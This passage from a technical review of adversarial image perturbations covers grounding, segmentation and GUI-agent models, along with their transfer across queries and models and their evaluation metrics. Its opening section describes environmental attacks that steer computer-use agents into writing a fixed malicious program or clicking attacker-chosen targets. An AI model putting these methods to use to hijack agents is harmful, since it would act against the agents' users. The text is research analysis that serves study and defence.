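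ScreenSpot-v2 already has the data for a first test. Of its 1,272 tasks, 896 have another marked element on the same screenshot, and presumably most of those elements have their own instruction. An experimenter could compute the perturbation with one instruction and test it with the other. If the attack is meant to send every click to one chosen target, the test would have to leave out instructions that ask for that target, since a click on "Buy" is the right answer to "buy this item".

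Work on agents comes closer to such a test. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) has the same goal as CroPA, to get one chosen response to many different questions. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, pursued this goal with an agent that controls a computer. Using one user prompt and one screenshot, they altered a patch covering about a seventh of the screen so that the agent would write a fixed malicious program. On the same screenshot with twelve new prompts, the agent wrote that exact program 57% to 100% of the time when it always chose its most probable token, and 31% to 66% of the time when it sampled tokens according to their probabilities. The agent never wrote it when given the original prompt with new screenshots.

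A fixed answer can thus survive a new query even when the attacker optimised with only one query, and it can be far more sensitive to a new image. However, the new prompts changed little of the text the agent receives. That text runs to 4,000 to 5,200 tokens at each step, mostly standing instructions and a list of what is on the screen, and the user's request is a small part. A grounding model often receives little text beyond the query.

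*EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to forcing a fixed click under changed wording. It altered the pixels of a whole web page so that an agent would click one randomly chosen coordinate. On artificial blog pages, an agent running the model Gemma-3 clicked that exact coordinate 98.8% of the time with the original prompt and 95.7% of the time with a paraphrase. This shows transfer to rewordings, but not to requests for another element. The success rates are much higher than MissClick's, despite a stricter goal and the same perturbation budget. The attack ran for 2,500 steps instead of 100, which suggests that the screenshot studies may understate what an attacker can do with more steps.

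A fixed coordinate is useful only while the page doesn't change. The agents that Han and colleagues attacked choose from a list of labelled elements, and the labels change when the page loads with different products. When they adapted an earlier attack to produce one fixed label, the agent clicked the attacker's product in only 16.6% to 18.4% of cases. Their own attack, which updates the target label for each version of the page during optimisation, reached 85.4% to 96.2%. They computed each perturbation with one set of user requests and tested it with another, on page versions already used in the optimisation.

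The same experiment shows that an attack can succeed without making the model ignore the query. When the altered product was visible but unrelated to the request, the agents clicked it only 1.8% to 3.0% of the time. The perturbation apparently made the agents choose the product over others that also fitted the request. A seller would prefer this to an image that captures every query, because clicks unrelated to the user's request would soon attract attention.

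Chameleon, the attack that Han and colleagues later adapted, originally avoided the problem of moving targets. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, trained one image to make the agent open a fixed web address, which doesn't depend on the layout. At twice the usual budget, with new instructions and new page contents, the image worked 32.6% of the time on OS-Atlas and 26.2% on UI-TARS, another model built for screens. The page and the instruction changed together, so these rates don't show how much of the failure came from the new instruction. The results of Aichberger and colleagues suggest that the new page was the larger obstacle.

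### How much wording matters without an attack

Any test with several instructions also has to allow for how unreliable these models are when the wording changes. Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, ran three models on 390 steps from real websites, each with two instructions for the same element. A direct instruction names the element, as in "Click on 'Submit' button". A relational one locates it by a neighbour, as in "Click on the button above 'Email'". Accuracy on the unaltered screenshots, in percent, was:

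| Model | Direct | Relational |
|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 92.8 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9 | 45.0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0 | 35.0 |

This doesn't show up on the usual benchmarks because they give each target a single instruction, which usually names it. UI-TARS-1.5 scores 89.7% on ScreenSpot-v2, but it misses the element 65% of the time when given the relational instruction, even without an attack. If an experimenter computed a perturbation with the direct instruction, tested it with the relational one, and counted every miss as a success, they would report 65% transfer even if the perturbation did nothing.

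Keeping only the instructions that the model follows correctly on the clean screenshot, as Ran and Zhao do, removes most but not all of this error. Wang, Sikka and colleagues also changed the look of page elements and the order of buttons, without trying to mislead the model. Average accuracy barely moved, but 14.9% of individual answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. About 12% of the answers that had been right became wrong. A restyled page differs far more visibly from the original than an image within an attack budget does, so the error in an attack experiment should be smaller. Testing random noise of the same size as the perturbation on the same instructions would show how much smaller.

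A relational instruction also changes which parts of the screen matter. To follow "the button above 'Email'", the model has to find the word "Email" first, while for "the Submit button" it only has to find the button's own label. If an attack works by disguising that label, the model might still find the button by its position above "Email", whereas an attack that forces a fixed click would have to work for both instructions. GUI-Perturbed pairs such instructions for the same element and screenshot, so an experimenter could use it to compare the two kinds of attack.

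## Do perturbations built on a proxy model fool other grounding models?

Perturbations built on a proxy model fool closely related models but do much less damage to grounding models with a different design or training. A universal perturbation computed on SAM3 cuts the mask AP of the newer SAM3.1 by about 70%. One computed on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, lowers the accuracy of the grounding model ALBEF by about 3 percentage points. Some recent papers report much larger drops, partly because their attacks change the query as well as the image.

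### Why a new model is harder than a new query

A proxy model stands in for a model whose weights the attacker can't see, just as a proxy text stands in for an unknown query. Suppose an attacker computes a perturbation on EVF-SAM with the query "the cup left of the laptop". Testing it on EVF-SAM with "the red cup" changes only the query. Testing it on DMMI changes only the model if the original query is kept, and changes both if the query is "the red cup".

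When only the query changes, the image still passes through the encoder that the attacker optimised against. A new model has its own encoder, which may hardly react to the perturbation. For a small perturbation made in one gradient step, the effect on the new model's loss is roughly

change in loss ≈ ε · Σ sign(g_proxy,i) · g_new,i, with the sum over all pixel values i

where g_proxy and g_new are the two models' gradients and the attacker wants the loss to rise. Each pixel value on which the gradients agree in sign helps the attack, and each one on which they disagree works against it. Two queries to one model share at least part of the path from the pixels to the answer, so their gradients have a reason to agree. Two separately trained models share only what they happen to have learned alike.

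Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, tried to separate the photograph's influence on a perturbation from the proxy model's. They used CLIP to compute perturbations from the photograph, from random noise and from the average of all images in the dataset, then added each one to the photograph. The perturbations from noise and from the average image lost more of their success on ALBEF and on TCL, a model with ALBEF's design and different training, but kept more of it on another version of CLIP. Yu and colleagues scaled each success rate by its value on the proxy, so the comparison shows how much of an attack's success survives but not how strong the attack was on the proxy.

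Their attack, DeBias-Attack, uses this finding to correct the gradient. It optimises a reference perturbation on the average image with a little noise, then removes 90% of the main gradient's component in the direction of the reference gradient. For example, if the main gradient is (3, 4) and the reference gradient is (1, 0), the corrected one is (0.3, 4). The attack then adds this corrected direction to the gradient of the perturbation it will keep.

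### How ALBEF grounds a phrase

The standard test of transfer to grounding starts from image-text retrieval, the task of finding the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption. The attacker uses CLIP or ALBEF to compute a perturbation that makes an image match its captions less well. The test then measures how well a version of ALBEF trained for grounding finds objects in perturbed RefCOCO+ images.

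CLIP encodes the image and the text separately and compares the results. ALBEF also has separate encoders, but adds a multimodal encoder in which the words attend to patches of the image. It uses this encoder's output to score how well the text and image match. To ground a phrase, ALBEF computes the matching score for the phrase and the whole image, then uses the gradient of that score to make a heat map of the patches that most affected the match. ALBEF doesn't output boxes, so the heat map is used to rank candidate boxes from a separate detector. The top box is taken as ALBEF's answer and scored by the usual IoU rule.

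Lowering the matching score is enough to attack retrieval, but an attack on grounding has to change the ranking of the boxes. Suppose the red cup's box has a heat of 0.6 and the white cup's has 0.3. If a perturbation halves both, the phrase matches the image less well, but ALBEF still picks the red cup. Accuracy is also unlikely to reach zero, because even a random choice among a few candidate boxes is sometimes right.

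When ALBEF is both the proxy and the target, the retrieval and grounding versions share their design and pretraining but differ in their final training. Such a test provides little evidence about transfer to an unfamiliar model.

### From a 5-point drop to a 20-point drop

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-level Guidance Attack*, found that a perturbation that pushes an image away from one caption on the proxy model often leaves it close to another correct caption on the new model. Of the cases in which an earlier single-caption attack fooled ALBEF, 50.5% failed on TCL for this reason. Their own attack, SGA, cut the share to 28.9%. SGA takes about five captions per image and replaces one word in each to make it match the image less well. It then optimises the image, at five sizes, to move away from all the altered captions at once. Using several texts therefore helps an attack transfer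 to new models as well as new queries.

SGA fooled ALBEF itself 97% of the time on retrieval. When Lu and colleagues gave SGA-altered images to the grounding version of ALBEF, accuracy on the RefCOCO+ validation split fell only from 58.46% to 53.55%. The gap is consistent with how ALBEF ranks boxes, although altered captions also helped the retrieval attack.

The universal attack HRA, from January 2026, produced a far larger drop. Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026), in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, computed one perturbation from the photographs and captions of Flickr30K and added it to every RefCOCO+ image. The loss pushes an altered image's features away from those of the clean image and its caption. To keep the perturbation from fitting the proxy too closely, each update combines the current gradient with the previous one and an estimate of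 the next few. The attack is run a few steps ahead to get this estimate, and two steps gave the best balance between success and computing time.

HRA also changes the text, so its grounding results reflect both the image perturbation and the text change. It masks words in the training captions to find the ones that matter most, tests which of them do the most damage when inserted into other sentences, and puts one such word into each test query. HRA's two variants use the same image perturbation and differ only in which word of the query they replace. With CLIP as the proxy, they reduced ALBEF's accuracy to 34.21% and 32.85%.

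Because HRA changes a word in the query as well as the image, its result is a poor measure of what an altered image can do alone. RefCOCO+ expressions are so short that one word is more than a quarter of a typical query. If "the red cup" becomes "the red bicycle", even a model that works perfectly would not be expected to mark the cup. HRA's retrieval results show how much the word can matter. When ALBEF was used to find images from their captions, an attack computed on CLIP succeeded 70.3% of the time with both changes, 58.0% with the changed word alone and 21.2% with the altered image alone.

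ETU, an earlier universal attack in the same tests, gives a fairer estimate of the image perturbation's effect because it leaves the text unchanged. It lowered ALBEF's grounding accuracy by 2.7 points with CLIP as the proxy and by 5.8 points with ALBEF as the proxy. HRA's image perturbation is probably somewhat stronger than ETU's. In a captioning test, where there is no query to change, HRA reduced agreement with human captions about one and a half times as much as ETU when both used CLIP, but only 5% more when both used ALBEF. If grounding followed the same pattern, HRA's image perturbation alone would lower ALBEF's accuracy by about 4 points with CLIP as the proxy and 6 with ALBEF, instead of the reported 18 and 20.

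In *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (November 2026), Shen, Zhang and colleagues reported a 16-point drop at a much smaller budget. Their attack, RAO, stores the gradients from earlier steps and mixes them at random into ten candidate directions. It makes a small trial move along each, computes a new gradient at every trial point that passes a check, and adds up the resulting updates. The perturbation therefore depends less on the gradient at any single point.

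The check is easy to pass because a trial point only has to beat the unaltered image. After a few steps the current perturbation already does that, so nearly every nearby point should pass. Most of the benefit probably comes from sampling many gradients, up to eleven per step where ordinary PGD uses one, rather than from choosing between them.

In retrieval, RAO alters captions as well as images. With CLIP as the proxy and TCL as the target, its attacks on searches for images succeeded 53.0% of the time when it altered both, 40.4% when it altered only the caption and 18.7% when it altered only the image. The grounding scores don't separate the effects of the two changes, so the altered image may account for less than the full 16 points.

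Accuracy on the RefCOCO+ validation split, in percent, was:

| Attack | Proxy model | Image budget | Clean | Attacked | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA, original result | ALBEF | 2/255 | 58.46 | 53.55 | 4.91 |
| SGA, as tested against RAO | ALBEF | 2/255 | 58.46 | 50.56 | 7.90 |
| RAO | ALBEF | 2/255 | 58.46 | 42.42 | 16.04 |
| ETU | CLIP | 12/255 | 51.24 | 48.50 | 2.74 |
| ETU | ALBEF | 12/255 | 51.24 | 45.49 | 5.75 |
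| HRA | CLIP | 12/255 | 51.24 | 32.85 | 18.39 |
| HRA | ALBEF | 12/255 | 51.24 | 31.58 | 19.66 |

The attacked scores can't be ranked across papers. HRA's tests start from a version of ALBEF that is 7 points less accurate than the one in the RAO tests, so an attacked score of 45% is a smaller loss for HRA than for RAO. The drops in accuracy aren't directly comparable either. HRA and ETU use one perturbation for all images, which is harder than computing a new one for each image, but their budget is six times RAO's. DeBias-Attack lowered accuracy from 58.46% to 44.31% with a budget of 8/255, while RAO caused a larger drop with a quarter of that budget.

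Another problem is that the two rows for SGA disagree. Shen and colleagues list the same scores as Lu and colleagues for an older attack, Co-Attack, but their score for SGA is 3 points lower on this split and 7 points lower on one of the test splits. Running the same attack differently can therefore change its score by as much as the gap between two published methods. In Shen and colleagues' comparison, for example, RAO beat the best of its eight rivals by 2.6 points on the validation split.

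### Close relatives and strangers

Transfer within the SAM3 family is much stronger. Wang and colleagues took UCD, the universal perturbation they had computed on SAM3, and applied it unchanged to SAM3.1. Mask AP was:

| Dataset | SAM3.1, clean | SAM3.1, attacked | Share lost by SAM3.1 | Share lost by SAM3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SACo-Gold | 59.87 | 14.43 | 76% | 72% |
| LVIS | 51.05 | 22.17 | 57% | 52% |
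| RefCOCO | 32.94 | 11.24 | 66% | 76% |
| PhraseCut | 26.07 | 7.37 | 72% | 73% |
| OpenImages | 58.81 | 13.10 | 78% | 72% |
| Average | 45.75 | 13.66 | 70% | 68% |

The perturbation damages SAM3.1 as much as the model it was built on. Wang and colleagues point out that SAM3.1 processes noun phrases the same way and keeps the same presence score. Its image features are probably also similar, since UCD relies heavily on damaging them. An attacker can apparently reuse a perturbation after such an update, but this is weak evidence that it would work on another developer's grounding model.

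*Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* reports similar results for AdvPCS, the attack optimised against text, points and boxes. It tests transfer between SAM3-style models under text prompts and concludes that perturbations made on one model also degrade the others. In its main results for text prompts on images, mean IoU fell from 72.65% to 0.61% on SAM3.1 and from 75.06% to 11.19% on EfficientSAM3, a smaller model trained to imitate SAM3. These figures count as transfer only if the same perturbation was used on all the models, which the description does not make clear. The paper warns that AdvPCS may not work on SAM, SAM2 or conventional segmentation models, because it targets the prediction that a concept is present.

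CroPA transferred far less well than UCD. Luo and colleagues found a success rate of about 10% between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, and almost no transfer between less similar models. Even BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP use different language models in these tests (OPT-2.7b and Vicuna-7b), so the altered image has to make a language model the attacker never used produce the exact target word. UCD only has to stop SAM3.1 from finding things, so the gap between CroPA's 10% success rate and the 70% loss under UCD reflects the attacks' different goals as well as the different models.

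In retrieval, where more models are available for comparison, being related isn't the whole explanation either. ETU perturbations computed on a version of CLIP with a vision transformer had these success rates when the target had to find the right caption:

| Target | Success rate |
|---|---|
| CLIP with ResNet50 | 56.8% |
| CLIP with ResNet101 | 52.5% |
| CLIP with a coarser vision transformer | 22.6% |
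| CLIP with a larger vision transformer | 20.9% |
| TCL | 18.6% |
| ALBEF | 13.1% |

Other versions of CLIP are easier to fool than ALBEF, as expected, but attack success rates are high only on the versions that use ResNets, an older type of image encoder. The two that use vision transformers are only slightly easier to fool than TCL, even though their design is closest to the proxy's.

### Why transfer differs by direction

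Perturbations can transfer well from one model to another but poorly in the other direction. With ETU, perturbations built on the vision transformer version of CLIP fool the ResNet50 version 56.8% of the time, but those built on ResNet50 fool the vision transformer only 9.3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some models capture features that others have learned, but not vice versa.

Their results also support the simpler explanation that the ResNet is easier to fool whatever the proxy. ETU perturbations built on ALBEF and TCL fooled the ResNet 26.6% and 27.6% of the time, but the vision transformer only 10.1% and 9.2%. Lu and colleagues likewise found the ResNet version of CLIP less robust when they attacked each model directly. An attacker who tests a perturbation on a fragile target could therefore mistake the target's weakness for good transfer.

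Which direction transfers better also depends on what the attack changes. When the target had to find the right caption, RAO transferred better from ALBEF to CLIP (62.3%) than from CLIP to ALBEF (32.0%). In Lu and colleagues' tests, an attack that only replaced words in the captions showed a gap in the same direction (29.3% from ALBEF to CLIP, 9.6% in reverse). With ETU, which changes only the image, the gap was small and reversed (10.1% from ALBEF to CLIP, 13.1% from CLIP to ALBEF). RAO's result is therefore a poor guide to which model makes the better proxy for an attacker who can't change the query. All these comparisons come from retrieval, and the grounding tests used CLIP only as a proxy.

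### Aiming at the regions that the text describes

If models rely on different parts of an image, a perturbation aimed at the parts the proxy relies on most may miss those the new model uses. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests for such differences by comparing the most important 20% of image patches for different models. For a CLIP encoder and LLaVA, a model that answers in text, the two sets had an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.112. This is no better than chance, since two random sets would share 4% of the image and together cover 36%, giving an IoU of 0.111.

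Grad-ECLIP, which finds the patches that make CLIP match an image with a short description of it, improved agreement with LLaVA's important patches. The IoU rose to 0.223, twice the level of chance, though most of the patches still differed.

The GDA attack uses a one-sentence description from GPT-4o to decide where the perturbation should be strongest. By default, every pixel gets a fifth of the average budget, and the rest is divided among pixels in proportion to their relevance to the description. The loss pushes the whole image away from the description and from the image's original features. An additional term splits the description into noun phrases and changes the features of the patches tied to each one. For "a red cup beside a laptop", this term would act on the cup and the laptop separately.

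The shifting of the budget makes comparisons harder. GDA's average budget is 8/255, but the formula lets individual pixels exceed it. If all the relevant pixels lay in one quarter of the image and were equally relevant, each would get

1.6/255 + 6.4/255 ÷ 0.25 = 27.2/255

This is more than three times the usual limit. Zhang and colleagues say the perturbation is bounded by 8/255, but that is true of every pixel only if they applied a further limit. If they didn't, part of GDA's advantage may come from larger changes to the pixels that matter.

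In captioning tests with a single CLIP model as the proxy, GDA succeeded 55.4% of the time on LLaVA, 39.0% on Qwen2.5-VL and 41.2% on InternVL3. The best earlier attack, which works on the image features alone, reached 46.0%, 31.4% and 31.6%. The tests on commercial models used stronger versions of both attacks, optimised against three CLIP models while varying the input image. GDA then succeeded 80.0% of the time on GPT-4o and 81.7% on GPT-5.4, compared with 64.3% and 63.7% for the earlier attack. Another model judged whether the captions were wrong.

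GDA's name refers to how it chooses regions, and its tests cover captioning, classification and question answering, but not box or mask prediction. A wrong caption doesn't show that the model would fail to locate an object. Concentrating the perturbation on the described objects may make the attack less reliable for grounding. If the description mentions the red cup and the laptop but leaves out the white cup, the white cup may get little more than the minimum perturbation, and a query for it may still work. An owner who wants to protect everything in a photograph would need a description that covers every object, which would spread the perturbation thinly again.

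### Tests that change the model and the query together

The test of ETU from CLIP to ALBEF is the clearest case for referring expressions in which both the model and the query are new. The attack uses captions of Flickr30K photographs but is tested on unfamiliar RefCOCO+ images, with short referring expressions and a different task, so the drop of 2.7 points doesn't show which change weakened the attack most. When ALBEF itself is the proxy, the drop is 5.8 points, so the other changes leave the attack weak even with a closely related model.

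UCD's test on SAM3.1 also changes the model, images and queries together, and the attack still works. Some of the test phrases may have appeared in training, since the datasets share common nouns. CroPA's test between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP changes the model and the prompt, but not the image. The SGA and RAO tests keep ALBEF as the model, and their descriptions don't specify whether the proxy text was the same referring expression later given to the grounding model. GDA's captioning test changes the model, but a request to describe the whole image doesn't single out an object.

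To tell the effects apart, an experimenter could compute perturbations on EVF-SAM with one expression and score them in four ways: on EVF-SAM and on DMMI, each with the original expression and with a held-out one. Suppose the attack succeeded on 90% of cases with neither changed, 45% with a new query and 30% with a new model. If the two changes weakened it independently, success with both would be

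90% × (45/90) × (30/90) = 15%

A higher rate would mean that perturbations that still work on a new query also tend to work on a new model, perhaps because they damage features that many models use. An attacker could then use success on held-out queries to choose which perturbations to try on a model whose weights are secret.

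## Are the attacks measured well and compared fairly with baselines?

The usual measures can detect a strong attack, but some give good scores to the wrong outcome. Comparisons between attacks are also often unreliable. The clearest example is UAP-SAM2, the universal attack that Zhou and colleagues built for SAM2. Three papers from 2026 used it as a baseline on SAM3. It had almost no effect in one, halved the overlap between predicted masks and correct masks in another, and removed nearly every mask in the third.

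### How the measures score one small object

Suppose the red cup covers 1,000 pixels of a photograph that has 100,000, and the white cup is the same size. Chen and colleagues would score the answer to "the red cup" by ASR@30, which looks only at the mask's size, by IoU, and by agreement with an empty mask:

agreement = (pixels outside the returned mask) / (all pixels in the image)

| Returned mask | Agreement with an empty mask | ASR@30 | IoU |
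|---|---|---|---|
| The whole red cup | 99% | attack fails | 1.00 |
| 250 pixels of the red cup | 99.75% | attack succeeds | 0.25 |
| The whole white cup | 99% | attack fails | 0 |
| The whole photograph | 0% | attack fails | 0.01 |
| Nothing | 100% | attack succeeds | 0 |

For a small object, a perfect mask can already score 99% on agreement with an empty mask, so even a complete attack can add only one point. Large objects leave more room for the score to rise, so they dominate the average. The point-based attacks on EVF-SAM barely worked but still scored 89% to 92%.

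Agreement is a more useful measure when we calculate how much of the possible rise an attack achieves. On RefCOCO, agreement was 88.95% under Attack-SAM, 93.79% under the single-text attack and 98.49% under the multi-text attack. The two text-based attacks therefore achieved 44% and 86% of the possible rise from Attack-SAM's agreement to 100%, which is close to their ASR@30 of 37% and 82%.

ASR@30 ignores the mask's position, so it suits the owner of a private photograph, who doesn't want the model to extract anything, but not an attacker who wants a robot to pick up the wrong cup. IoU has the opposite weakness, because a mask of the whole photograph scores almost zero even though it includes the cup the owner wanted to hide.

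Chen and colleagues also tried size thresholds from 10% to 50%, and their method led at all of them, so the ranking doesn't depend on the choice of 30%. But all these thresholds ignore the mask's position.

### IoU thresholds, average precision and cgF1

The choice of IoU threshold can change how strong an attack looks. In tests by Shen and colleagues, who designed the AUV attack, UAP-SAM2 cut the share of RefCOCO expressions with an IoU above 0.5 from 67.3% to 35.0%, a relative drop of 48%. The share above 0.9 fell from 30.4% to 8.3%, a relative drop of 73%. The images and perturbation were the same, but the stricter threshold also counts slightly damaged outlines as failures.

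Mask AP averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, and a mask with an IoU of 0.72 passes five of them. If an attack lowers every mask's IoU from 0.96 to 0.72, mean IoU falls by a quarter and AP falls by half.

Neither measure covers queries for objects that aren't in the image. Carion and colleagues designed cgF1 for SAM3 to include them. It multiplies two numbers:

cgF1 = 100 · F · M

F scores the masks for objects that are present, and it falls when masks are missing, wrong or superfluous. M is the correlation between whether the object is present and whether SAM3 returns anything. Let a and b be the numbers of present objects for which SAM3 does and doesn't return a mask, and c and d the same for absent objects. Then

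M = (ad − bc) / √( (a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d) )

Suppose SAM3 answers 90 of 100 queries for present objects, each with one perfect mask, and wrongly answers 10 of 100 queries for absent ones. F is 0.95 and M is 0.80, so cgF1 is 76. An attack that removes half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones lowers F to 0.62 and M to 0.46, and cgF1 falls to 29. The score drops by 62% even though only half the correct masks are gone, because each missing correct mask lowers both F and M.

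If the test has no queries for absent objects, c + d is zero and M has no value. Wang and colleagues, who designed UCD, therefore report cgF1 only for SACo-Gold and LVIS. Queries for absent objects also expose attacks that make the model return masks for things that aren't in the image. If SAM3 returned a mask for 90 of the 100 absent objects and handled the present ones as before, M and cgF1 would both be zero, but a test with only present objects would show no damage.

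cgF1 falls so steeply that its percentage losses aren't comparable with those of other measures. On one set of videos from SAM3's benchmark, Shen and colleagues found that UAP-SAM2 lowered cgF1 from 29.3 to 1.7, or 94%. On the same videos, it lowered pHOTA, a tracking score that also gives credit for following an object correctly between frames, from 60.7 to 23.9, or 61%.

### Does the loss explain the weak SegPGD baseline?

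Chen and colleagues compare their method with SegPGD as well as with the plain single-text and multi-text attacks. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, set out to make a segmentation model misclassify every pixel. They noticed that pixels which are already wrong continue to dominate the loss, so ordinary PGD wastes effort on them. SegPGD weights the two groups differently:

L = (1 − λ) · L_correct + λ · L_wrong, with λ = (t − 1) / 2T

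Here t is the current step and T is the number of steps. Over ten steps, λ rises from 0 to 0.45, so the attack first concentrates on the pixels that are still correct and later treats correct and incorrect pixels almost equally.

ASR@30 on RefCOCO, in percent, was:

| Model | One text, plain attack | One text, SegPGD | Several texts, plain attack | Several texts, SegPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVF-SAM | 36.6 | 34.8 | 81.7 | 45.1 |
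| EVF-SAM2 | 16.0 | 16.9 | 26.4 | 26.2 |
| DMMI | 43.1 | 34.4 | 66.0 | 55.5 |

Chen and colleagues attribute SegPGD's limits to the interaction between image and text. That can't explain the 37-point gap on EVF-SAM, because the plain multi-text attack uses the same proxy texts as SegPGD and doesn't perturb them either. The two attacks differ in their loss, and perhaps in other unreported settings.

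On EVF-SAM, the plain attack's loss keeps pushing a pixel's score down until it reaches −10. SegPGD's cross-entropy loss, which targets an empty mask, nearly stops pushing once the pixel has left the mask. As the score drops from 4 to −3, the cross-entropy gradient shrinks to about a twentieth of its size, while the plain attack's gradient shrinks to half. SegPGD should therefore leave a smaller margin for keeping the pixel out of the mask when the query is reworded.

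But the same weakness should also appear with one text, where the two attacks perform almost equally. Perhaps the SegPGD baseline kept its original goal of making every pixel wrong. The goals for different texts would then conflict, because the red cup's pixels should leave the mask for "the red cup" but enter the mask for "the laptop". The evidence for this is mixed, since the masks on EVF-SAM mostly shrank. Chen and colleagues don't give the adapted loss, so the cause is unclear. They could test this explanation by running the plain attack's loss and SegPGD's loss with the same target mask, texts and number of steps.

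SegPGD is a strong baseline on EVF-SAM2. With several texts, it reduced mean IoU on RefCOCO to 42.9%, compared with 47.3% for the plain attack, and it also had a higher ASR@30 on RefCOCOg (28.7% against 24.0%).

The DMMI results show how ASR@30 can favour an attack designed for it. With one text on RefCOCO+, mean IoU was 18.0% under SegPGD and 16.6% under the plain attack, so the masks were almost equally wrong. But ASR@30 was 25.9% for SegPGD and 35.0% for the plain attack, evidently because SegPGD left larger masks in the wrong places.

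Gu and colleagues also warn that attacks on segmentation need many steps, and that short runs make a model look more robust than it is. With 100 steps, they reduced mean IoU to almost zero on a model trained to resist attacks. Since it is uncertain how many steps Chen and colleagues used, all their attacks may be weaker than they could be.

### One baseline, three results

The UAP-SAM2 loss has three terms. One pushes the model to label the object's pixels as background, another pushes the image features away from those of the clean frame, and the third makes the features of consecutive frames differ. Zhou and colleagues divide each frame into regions and place a random prompt in each, so that the attack does not depend on one prompt.

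All three SAM3 papers adapted this attack and tested it with text:

| | Tests of UCD | Tests of AUV | Tests of AdvPCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 8/255 | 10/255 | 10/255 |
| Data used to compute the perturbation | 100 photographs | YouTube-VOS videos, 8 frames from each | 100 SA-Co videos, 15 frames from each |
| Passes over the data | 1, with two updates per photograph | 10 | 15 |
| Test data | RefCOCO | RefCOCO | SA-Co videos |
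| Measure | mask AP | mean IoU | mean IoU |
| Score, clean → attacked | 57.3 → 56.6 | 60.9 → 32.1 | 68.5 → 1.2 |

The difference in measure can't explain why Wang and colleagues found so little damage. In the tests of AUV, the share of masks that passed fell by roughly half or more at IoU thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Mask AP averages over that range, so similar damage should have cut Wang and colleagues' score by at least about half, but it fell by 1%.

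The use of video doesn't explain the difference either. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* reports that UAP-SAM2 lowered mean IoU from 87.5% to 4.4% on still frames from SA-Co. Wang and colleagues found that mask AP fell only from 65.7 to 57.3 on SACo-Gold, which also pairs images with noun phrases.

The training images and prompts don't look responsible either. Half of Wang and colleagues' photographs come from LVIS, which uses the same MS-COCO collection as RefCOCO, so their perturbation should have had the easier test. Wang and colleagues don't specify which prompts they gave UAP-SAM2, but Shen and colleagues optimised it with scattered points and still found a large effect on text queries.

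The small difference between budgets of 8/255 and 10/255 could matter more than its size suggests. UCD had little effect at 4/255 and a large effect at 8/255, and UAP-SAM2 may have a similar threshold between 8/255 and 10/255. But lowering the budget from 10/255 to 8/255 made little difference for AUV. On DAVIS videos with mask prompts, SAM3's score under attack rose only from 8.4 to 12.3.

Training length differs far more. Wang and colleagues' schedule allows a few hundred updates, while ten passes over the 3,471 training videos of YouTube-VOS make about 35,000 if each video produces one. They gave every baseline the same schedule as UCD, which may favour UCD because they chose the schedule for it. Their learning rate of 0.03 also lets one update change a pixel value by almost the entire budget of 8/255 (0.031), which may suit some losses better than others.

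However, at least one baseline still works well with short training. GRAT, an earlier attack on SAM and models derived from it, lowered average mask AP from 59.4 to 21.8 on the same schedule, which is 93% of the reduction UCD achieved.

The adaptation may also have weakened UAP-SAM2. Its third term needs consecutive frames, which a set of unrelated photographs doesn't have, and Wang and colleagues don't explain how they handled it. The published formulas could also be misread, because minimising them pushes features apart only if "cos" stands for a distance, and pulls them together if it stands for ordinary cosine similarity. The code released by Zhou and colleagues should settle which is meant, and there is no evidence that Wang and colleagues misread the formulas.

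Training length and the adaptation are the most likely causes, perhaps together with the budget. The results for the long-trained version of UAP-SAM2 have some independent support. On DAVIS videos with point prompts, mean IoU fell from 69.7 to 24.2 in the AdvPCS tests. In tests by Shen and colleagues, a score that averages mask overlap with outline accuracy fell from 72.1 to 23.9. AdvPCS shares six authors with UAP-SAM2, but Shen and colleagues are a separate group.

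An experimenter could test the explanation directly by running UAP-SAM2 with each combination of perturbation limit (8/255 or 10/255) and update count (200 or 35,000), then scoring all four perturbations on the same RefCOCO images by both mask AP and mean IoU.

The AdvPCS tests and those of Shen and colleagues agree on UAP-SAM2 but not on every baseline. With box prompts on DAVIS and the same budget, DarkSAM lowered SAM3's score from 88.1 to 87.4 in the AdvPCS tests and from 89.1 to 52.5 in Shen and colleagues' tests. The two groups computed their perturbations on different videos, and each had to adapt DarkSAM, which was designed for the original SAM.

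The papers also use different baselines. GRAT was the strongest baseline in the UCD tests, but neither of the other papers includes it. Both of those papers include UAD, but Wang and colleagues do not. UAD changes image features to resemble those of a deformed picture. Shen and colleagues found that it lowered cgF1 from 29.3 to 2.4 on one set of videos, nearly as far as UAP-SAM2 did. None of the three papers compares UCD, AUV and AdvPCS with one another.

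### Small samples and single seeds

Wang and colleagues averaged their results over three samples of 100 images per dataset, but they don't report how much the results varied between samples. Three of their baselines, including DarkSAM, raised SAM3's mask AP on RefCOCO by 0.2 to 0.8 points. These attacks weren't meant to improve SAM3's performance, so the increases give a rough idea of how much an ineffective perturbation can change the score by chance. UAP-SAM2 lowered mask AP by 0.7 points, which is no larger than the biggest of these increases.

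UCD's lead over GRAT is probably real, because UCD scored lower on all five datasets. The size of the lead is less certain. It was 5.4 points on RefCOCO but only 1.3 on LVIS and 0.6 on PhraseCut.

Repeating the test with other images measures only part of the uncertainty, because the perturbation also depends on its random starting pattern and on which training images the attacker happens to draw. The AdvPCS experiments used a fixed random seed of 30, and repeating them with three more seeds changed the results little. The extra seeds were tried only on AdvPCS, so the variation in the baselines is unknown.

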